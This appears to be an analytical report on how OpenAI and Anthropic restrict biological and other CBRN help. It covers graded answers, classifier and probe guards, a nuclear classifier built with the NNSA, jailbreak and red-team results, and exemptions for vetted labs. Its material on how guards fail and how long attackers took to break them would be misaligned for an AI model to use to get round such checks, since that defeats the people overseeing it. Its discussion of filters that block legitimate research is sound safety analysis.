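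OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company will continue to refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable someone to make a bioweapon. On dual-use subjects such as virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, OpenAI trains its models to discuss the science without giving actionable steps. It considers step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting risky in the wrong hands. It errs on the side of caution for the general public and planned a separate access route for vetted institutions.

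Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers blocked a "narrow range" of information about biological weapons and did not block most other biology. Professional life science remained an ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) mentioned that Benchling was using Claude to help researchers structure data and that Biomni was using it to speed up bioinformatics.

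OpenAI limited the detail of answers across a wide area of biology, while Anthropic blocked a small area and answered more freely outside it. OpenAI's approach assumes that experts can fill in the missing steps but novices can't. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this, since its novices mostly failed at practical work, where troubleshooting would help. But working scientists often want those missing steps from the model too. The approach also offers less protection against a malicious expert, who might need only an idea or a general strategy. Teran reports that OpenAI was concerned about ChatGPT agent helping experts, too, to create, modify and use known biological threats.

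A narrow block hinders researchers much less than a broad one, but if Anthropic left a dangerous subject off its list, only the model's own training could prevent the model from giving a detailed answer.

### Three requests

Suppose a student asks how the influenza virus gets into a human cell. Any biology textbook explains this, so OpenAI classes the question as green and Anthropic's 2025 rules clearly permit it. Anthropic did not intend those measures to block isolated, widely available facts, even facts about weapons, but in practice they often do.

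Suppose a vaccine laboratory asks why its weakened virus has stopped growing well in cell culture. Under OpenAI's rules this question is yellow, and a member of the public would probably be told the usual kinds of cause but not given a protocol for working through them. The result is harder to predict under Anthropic's 2025 rules. The question belongs in the middle category if the virus or the technique is relevant to a weapon, but when Anthropic described its classifiers, it gave outcomes only for harmful and permitted requests, not for those in between. A laboratory working on a mild virus would most likely have got a full answer.

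In a third case, someone asks for help growing a virus and adds that they want to make people ill. Both companies' rules call for a refusal, and the request violates Anthropic's usage policy regardless of how the model responds. OpenAI may also review the account.

The third request is the easiest to sort, but an attacker can leave out its last sentence, and then it looks much like the vaccine laboratory's request. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The model also can't check the claim of an honest virologist who says the work is for a vaccine. Because the content of their requests doesn't distinguish the attacker from the virologist, the developer has to restrict both, help both, or find out who they are.

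### How much of CBRN the restrictions cover

Anthropic's usage policy bans all four types of weapon, but the technical controls are much less even.

| Weapon type | Anthropic's 2026 thresholds | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | CB-1 and CB-2 | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Classifier guards since May 2025 |
| Chemical | CB-1 and CB-2 | Tracked, with High and Critical levels | Outside the first ASL-3 guards; by 2026 Fable's filters covered toxicology and drug design |
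| Radiological | None | Research category | No dedicated filter announced |
| Nuclear | None | Research category | A classifier monitoring part of Claude's traffic |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. When it created the research categories in April 2025, it said that the areas in them, including nuclear and radiological threats, did not yet meet these criteria. It did not say which criteria those two threats failed.

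Anthropic assesses radiological and nuclear threats outside its scaling policy. Its page of voluntary commitments lists both under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, along with chemical and biological threats, cyber offense and loss of control. Unlike CB-1, this assessment doesn't commit Anthropic to ASL-3 protections.

The most specific nuclear safeguard comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. A private company can't easily test for nuclear risks, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information from Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list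 at a classification level the company could use.

Anthropic built a classifier from the list. To test it without sharing users' conversations, the company generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop), and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

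These figures leave the false-positive rate uncertain. If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed, and those errors made up 3.8% of all 300 prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries and roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one in ten chance of flagging none of those 80.

Even a low error rate matters in real traffic, because nuclear weapons queries are rare. If harmless nuclear conversations outnumber concerning ones by 1,000 to one, a 1% error rate produces about ten false alarms for each real case. Anthropic found that in live use the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from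 Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage" of Claude traffic. The classifier therefore gives weaker protection than the biological guards, which act on requests as they arrive. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

No comparable tool appears to exist for radiological weapons. The published restrictions on radiological uses are the usage policy, general refusal training and the nuclear classifier, when it happens to catch them.

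### The widening of 2026

Anthropic abandoned its narrow approach to biology in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a filter blocked a query, the system sent it to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

The reason was that the model could give a different kind of help. The 2025 restrictions were aimed at people with basic training, who need guidance through known procedures. Anthropic said Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A well-funded group that already has trained staff may benefit more from help with advanced research, and most such help is dual-use. Anthropic cited a 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons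 programmes.

Switching to a fallback model is also a way to give a graded answer. OpenAI has the same model give less detail, while Anthropic has a less capable model answer instead. The vaccine laboratory from the earlier example would not get an answer from Fable 5, but it could still get a detailed one from Opus 5 if that model's safeguards allowed it. Anthropic can accept this because, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it judged Opus 5 less capable at long research projects that could lead to new discoveries.

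The first version of the Fable 5 filter was too broad even for Anthropic's purposes. The student's question about influenza would very probably have triggered it. In early August, Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from internal and outside experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and biology for their studies, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work.

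Professional research gained much less from the update. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the list and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. The update also kept a safety margin, so the filter still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless in case it has misclassified them.

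In September Anthropic extended these limits to Claude Opus 5.5. Test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* help explain why. On a 24-hour protein design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations, scored 79.1%. If Anthropic continues to match restrictions to capability, it will put more of its ordinary products behind the same filters with each new generation.

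In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions that month. It allowed Fable 5.1 users to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them, and reported 60% fewer false positives. In biology, it announced an access programme, developed with the US government, for scientists who wanted Mythos 5.1's advanced capabilities. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

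### What the restrictions cost researchers

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the newly released Fable 5 would send questions about biological and chemical research, among other subjects, to an earlier model. The restriction was especially awkward because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 partly for its ability in drug discovery.

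At launch, Anthropic reported that all of Fable 5's new safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how often biologists were interrupted. If one session in 25 came from a biologist, and the filters interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would be only 4%. The 85% reduction in fallbacks in August was also measured across all users. Many of those fallbacks probably came from everyday health questions, so a virologist might have noticed no change.

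Even an accurate false positive rate would leave out much of the burden on legitimate researchers. Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter firing on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. If Fable 5 blocks a legitimate vaccine project, the block is intended and does not count as a false positive. Anthropic states that its false positive rates in biology were among its lowest in September 2026, but a scientist could have most of a week's questions blocked without any of them counting toward those rates.

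The fallback also causes practical problems. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory, so a paper in a project folder can trigger a switch to the weaker model even if the user's question was harmless. The conversation then stays with that model until the user changes back, and the same material may set off the filter again. Companies that connect to Claude through its programming interface have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

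Researchers may also have to pay for requests that are refused. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, and charges separately for the weaker model's reply. It credits part of the cost of switching models. The company says the charge helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which often require many attempts. The charge is a sensible deterrent, but it also applies to legitimate researchers.

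It is harder to measure how much science the restrictions prevent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This 0.7-point gap suggests that the filters barely affect scientific work in general. But in protein design, one of the areas most likely to trigger them, the company published results only for Mythos and for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, so the filters' effect there is unknown.

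In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledged that it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model. The article also shows what outside scientists may be missing as a result. It presents results in protein design and analytical chemistry from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, and describes the work as typical of parts of early drug development.

Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months until a more precise filter was ready, which would have kept the model from everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It knew the filter would frustrate scientists, but it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it preferred to start with a filter that was too broad and then narrow it. It also points out that Opus 5 can still help with most legitimate requests. The company narrowed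 the filter within about two months, in the August update.

This is a good defense of the launch but a weaker one of the later restrictions. Professional biologists were still waiting in the autumn, and for them the remaining limits are a deliberate choice about who should have the model. Anthropic does have some evidence that the danger is not only theoretical. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. A filter designed around novices is least likely to stop trained researchers like these.

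OpenAI's graded answers also hinder legitimate researchers, because the detail withheld from the public is often what makes an answer useful in the lab. OpenAI accepts this for the sake of caution and has promised vetted institutions "maximally helpful models". Neither company appears to have published refusal rates for working biologists, which would be the most direct measure of the burden. The companies could collect this data from scientists who apply for exemptions, by running the same research questions with the public safeguards on and off.

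## Blocking requests and answers in real time

Training a model to refuse is the simplest way to enforce these rules, but it works poorly against people who try to get around it. In Anthropic's automated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of jailbreak prompts on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore add classifiers that can stop an answer partway through.

### How Anthropic builds a classifier guard

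*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's guards. The method starts with a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content written in ordinary English. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted content includes high-school chemistry and common medicines. Anthropic needs the permitted content because a classifier trained only on harmful chemistry would tend to block all chemistry. To change what the guard blocks, Anthropic edits the constitution and generates new training data.

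Anthropic trains the classifier on requests in every category and answers to them, written by a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples and applies known jailbreaks to them, so that the classifier learns to recognize the content in unfamiliar forms. The team also adds a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

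From these examples Anthropic trains two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the whole request and decides whether to block it. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training adjusts the classifier to make this sum small:

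loss = λ × (next-token loss) + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. Because this penalty applies at every token, the classifier learns to raise its estimate as early in a harmful answer as it can. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to ordinary language prediction.

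In use, the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate passes a threshold, and that decision is final. To train for this, Anthropic gradually replaces p_t, the current estimate, with the highest estimate so far in the answer. This change is spread over the first three quarters of training. As a result, a false alarm early in a harmless answer adds to the penalty for every token after it.

A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless questions, such as those from chemistry students. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An early prototype without such limits refused about 44% of the traffic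 on Claude.ai.

The improved version cut the success rate of the jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

On a sample of prompts from the team's red-teaming, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The 14% figure is low because testers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them.

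If the input classifier blocks a request, the user gets no answer. If the output classifier flags an answer, the answer breaks off. On models with the expanded biology restrictions, such as Fable 5, a weaker model then takes over. Blocking also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. During one round of red-teaming, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

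### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent checks text in two stages. A fast classifier first determines whether the text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model that takes more compute sorts it into OpenAI's traffic-light categories for biological content (red, yellow or green), which determine whether the user may see it. The system covers all of the agent's traffic and checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output.

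When the monitor finds an answer unsafe, OpenAI blocks it and starts an automated review, which human reviewers join when needed. Forbidden details could still appear briefly before the monitor stopped the final answer, because an agent shows users a summary of its work in progress. OpenAI considered it unlikely that these details would be specific enough to cause harm.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports the recall and precision of each stage. Recall is the share of the target content that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

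| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous biology from other biology, on hard cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Low precision in the topic classifier does little harm, because a recipe mislabeled as biology just goes to the reasoning monitor. Low recall is more serious, because the monitor never checks what the classifier misses. OpenAI therefore set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content.

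The monitor's scores look poor partly because OpenAI used a hard test, with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand. The scores still show how difficult it is to separate dangerous answers from acceptable ones. If half the test examples were dangerous (OpenAI gave no proportion), a precision of 64.7% would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable ones. OpenAI accepted such errors to catch more dangerous answers.

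The model's own training adds protection beyond the monitor. It produced a safe response to 87.9% of difficult prompts from biologists and 96.9% of a set resembling risky real traffic. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* called the training and the monitor moderately robust and warned that sophisticated users may bypass them more often than the test prompts did. This assessment is fair because an attacker can change their approach after a refusal, unlike a fixed set of prompts.

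### Cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's first input and output classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter. They also judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss answers that look harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the pair, but it needed 50% more computing.

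The team used a cascade to reduce the computation needed. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes roughly the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. Because the small classifier never blocks anything itself, it can flag generously without interrupting legitimate users.

The last and largest saving in computation came from a linear probe, which reuses the internal numbers, called activations, that a language model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

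Training a probe to classify unfinished text is difficult because two answers can open with the same harmless paragraph and only one go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the training towards the passages that the probe scores as most harmful, so it can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

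In the final design, the probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides whether to refuse based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic ran this design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 in a "shadow" deployment, which scores conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

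The table gives the results from Cunningham and colleagues. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
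| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% for a model like Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic advertised an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. Compared with the team's later version of the old design, which refused only 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system does.

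The gain in robustness is also less certain than it appears in the table. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found three or four. But if we treat the attempts as independent, even a system with the old rate would show one or no vulnerabilities more than a tenth of the time. The bounty terms, test questions and guarded models also changed between rounds.

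Anthropic reports that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Bounty participants found none for the cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI has also begun to classify activations. OpenAI added such classifiers for GPT-5.6, though for cyber abuse and not for biology.

### The automated tests of May 2025

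Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it tested the new biological classifiers for coverage and robustness. A coverage test measures how much of a subject the classifiers block when nobody is trying to evade them. Anthropic counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Question set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on subjects related to weapons | 64.6% |
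| Virology Capabilities Test, practical laboratory questions in virology | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |

Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the two public sets, because both leave out the most dangerous material to avoid spreading it. WMDP describes itself as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test excludes some clearly hazardous information. Many of their questions therefore fall outside what the classifiers should block. The internal trial tested the kind of attack that Anthropic feared most, so a miss there would have been a failure.

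Outsiders can't tell whether 64.6% and 72.3% are too low or too high, because Anthropic did not say how many of the questions its rules cover. The virology figure seems inconsistent with the company's description of its filters as narrow, because a working virologist who asked questions like those in the test would have had most of them blocked.

To test robustness, Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful questions written by a biologist, producing about 10,000 test prompts. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic then replayed attacks from its bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

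This is good evidence that the release version had not become weaker against known attacks. But testers had developed the replayed attacks against an early version, and nobody had adapted them to the release version. The company needed human testers to find out how well the classifiers block someone who learns from each refusal.

### Red-teaming by people

Sharma and colleagues had already invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Together, the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten test questions, with up to $15,000 on offer for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the team required detail similar to an unguarded model's, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions across all their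 reports.

The team used that result to illustrate why universality matters. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. The chance of getting one at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The steps in a real project are not independent or equally hard, and an attacker can retry failed steps, so the real protection is weaker than this calculation suggests. The prototype was also the version that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

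Anthropic next tested a more usable version of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four passed all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33.

Contestants had to adjust even a working method for each new question. Those who had already passed seven questions spent at least three more hours of active effort on the eighth. They also had an automatic grader to tell them how they were doing, which a real attacker lacks. The answers they extracted averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. Anthropic attributed much of this gap to contestants moving on as soon as they had a passing score.

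Anthropic named three limits on what these results prove about the system it released:

- **Different classifiers.** Anthropic had tuned the smaller, released ones to refuse less, and Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness rises with the size of the classifier.
- **Different questions.** In the earlier private programme, the hardest question fell in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A real attacker's questions might be nearer the easy end.
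- **Adapting testers.** Few systems had classifier guards at the time, and attackers could be expected to improve with practice.

Later results give some support to the last worry. When Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer version of the two-classifier design, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question at half detail or better, and reported that each took an average of 27 hours. The systems and questions had changed, so the fall from 50 hours to 27 isn't a clean measure of growing skill, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume breaking classifier guards will always take 50 hours.

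Successful attacks still tend to make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests attackers could find methods that reduce the score less.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from non-novel weapons to be "very low but not negligible". It based this judgment partly on the protection provided by classifier guards, which had been tested through bug bounties and other red-teaming.

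### Government and outside testers

OpenAI gave early versions of ChatGPT agent to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and reported findings from the UK institute. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for more testing.

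OpenAI showed the British testers its internal policy text and its monitor's reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't see. This made weak points easier to find, so the count of seven is a poor estimate of how many an outsider would have found. The test does show that a safeguard can have several universal weaknesses shortly before release, and that expert testers with inside knowledge are good at finding them.

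OpenAI also recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the agent was too cautious with safe biology.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated only some layers of safeguards. It judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure.

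Another trial tested whether novices could get useful help despite the safeguards without special skill. People with science backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents, one with search engines only and one with ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect and found none. But no group used the model without safeguards, so the result can't show whether the safeguards blocked useful help or the model could provide little even without them.

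Less has been published on how well newer guards work. Cunningham and colleagues thank both government institutes and FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's system but report no separate findings from them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated jailbreak tests on biological, violent and cyber requests, half of them from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. OpenAI found Astra much more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but ran the tests with the production classifiers off. The results therefore measure how well the model refuses by itself and can't be compared with Anthropic's classifier results.

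### False alarms when attacks are rare

The nuclear classifier's problem with rare queries gets worse when a classifier screens all of a company's traffic. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, and 10 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but the false-positive rate is close to published rates.

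The classifier catches 9 or 10 of the 10 attempts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in 1,000 is a real attempt. A higher detection rate would barely change that ratio, because even perfect detection would add less than one true flag on average.

Suppose every flagged conversation goes to a second classifier, which also detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and whose errors are independent of the first classifier's.

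| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one classifier | 9.5 | about 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| After both | 9.0 | about 100 | about 8% |

The second classifier removes 99% of the false alarms and loses an average of 0.5 true detections. A small team can carefully read 109 conversations, but not 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. But both may wrongly flag a question about growing a dangerous virus for a vaccine, for the same reason. If the second classifier repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain.

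Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They measured the agreement on jailbreak attempts, though, so it is only weak evidence about whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes on harmless biology. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

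OpenAI's two stages do a different job. The topic classifier reduces the monitor's workload by filtering out conversations about unrelated subjects, such as cooking and tax. It doesn't assess whether biology content is dangerous, so the reasoning monitor alone has to distinguish virologists from attackers.

Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic. In a later experiment, Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions before retraining and 21.5% after it.

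The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks the answer, 10,000 errors in 10 million conversations are a nuisance most users will never encounter. If it closes accounts or calls the police after a single flag, it will do so to about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker it catches.

The 95% detection rate applies to a single attempt. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20), but sets off 19 flags on average. A harmless user with 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of setting off any flags, though a biologist's chance would be higher.

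## Exemptions for vetted scientists and institutions

Better classifiers can prevent only some of the false alarms that biologists trigger. Anthropic points out that the maker of a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Only information about the sender can distinguish some of the maker's questions from an attacker's.

Biodefense has the same problem, because people who guard against a threat have to study it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduces Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds systems to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Its software has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence might do and write a detailed threat assessment. A filter that blocked all such analysis would keep it from attackers but would also hinder the people trying to catch their orders.

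AI companies make these exemptions through trusted access, in which the developer vets a user and then relaxes the filters for that user. The developer relies on the vetting and later monitoring to replace the lost protection.

### The programmes

Anthropic introduced its exemptions along with ASL-3 in May 2025, for organisations it already had a relationship with. Its two reports from that month differ on how much an exemption covered. Anthropic described "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions" in one, and said in the other that the real-time guards do not restrict the output these users get. A laboratory cleared for one kind of work would still be subject to the filters for all other work under the narrower version, while only the model's own refusals would prevent a dangerous answer under the broader one.

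At first, Anthropic had little formal procedure for exemptions. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same class of filters, it told researchers who needed access to contact its support team. It has since set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models whose safeguards are more permissive for biology.

OpenAI has several routes for vetted access. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Organisations can also apply to use its mainline models for biology through a web form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which doesn't require an existing account. GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences introduced in April 2026, has its own eligibility review.

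OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes trusted access the first of five lines of action, followed by medical countermeasures, early warning, preparedness and measuring results. It lists national laboratories, public-health teams, academic groups, companies and nonprofits among its "trusted defenders". OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* puts part of this plan into practice by giving approved projects free API access to GPT-Rosalind.

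| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives | What stays limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifier exemptions (2025) | Organisations with an established relationship | Relief from some real-time guards | Usage policy still applies; monitoring continues |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | A refined set of safeguards remains |
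| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Blocks on weaponization and other acute risks |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission fits the research | Mainline models for biology work | Only the uses in the approved application |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Research teams, including academic groups, nonprofits and small companies | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Projects must be defensive and have a clear public benefit |

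Neither company appears to have published how many organisations hold a biology exemption. OpenAI names a few partners, including Fourth Eon, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines for epidemics. Anthropic has given a figure for cybersecurity, saying it was extending Project Glasswing, its access programme for people who defend software, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

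These programmes cover general reasoning models, but these increasingly work together with biological design tools, which are specialised models that propose new proteins or DNA sequences. The Johns Hopkins laboratory, for instance, intends to build GPT-Rosalind into a protein-engineering platform that will screen mutant enzymes. OpenAI can vet the laboratory, but the laboratory decides which of its scientists may use the platform. Exemptions also depend on someone hosting the tool, because the developer of an open-weight design tool has no filter to relax for trusted users and no access to revoke.

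### An application from start to finish

A university laboratory developing a vaccine, for example, can apply for fuller answers from OpenAI's mainline models under the Trusted Access for Biology Research terms.

The person applying to OpenAI must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the institution and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must be consistent with the institution's mission. A vaccine group easily meets this requirement, but a marketing company that wanted help with virology would have to justify its request. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application and at any time afterwards.

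For its Special Access Program, OpenAI considers biosafety controls, security controls and the intended use. The Rosalind Biodefense form has separate sections on biosecurity, access controls and team readiness. Anthropic's 2025 criteria were the organisation's legitimacy, its information security and its record of following the usage policy. They did not mention laboratory biosafety, so a group that protected its computers well but handled pathogens carelessly could have met all three.

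In OpenAI's form, the customer warrants that it supervises its own people through channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. The customer also names one person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme. These are contractual promises, and the terms don't commit OpenAI to inspecting whether the customer keeps them.

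Once approved, the laboratory may use the models for the work described in its application. Possible uses include vaccine and diagnostic development, genomics, laboratory support, regulatory work and supervised scientific education. The laboratory could also expect the kind of troubleshooting advice that OpenAI withholds from the general public.

Under the Special Access Program, the models still refuse to produce content associated with weaponization. The biodefense plan also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. That exclusion is a condition of use, and OpenAI doesn't say whether a filter enforces it. The plan defines this research using US Executive Order 14292 or whatever framework replaces it, so a change in US policy could alter what an approved laboratory in another country may do.

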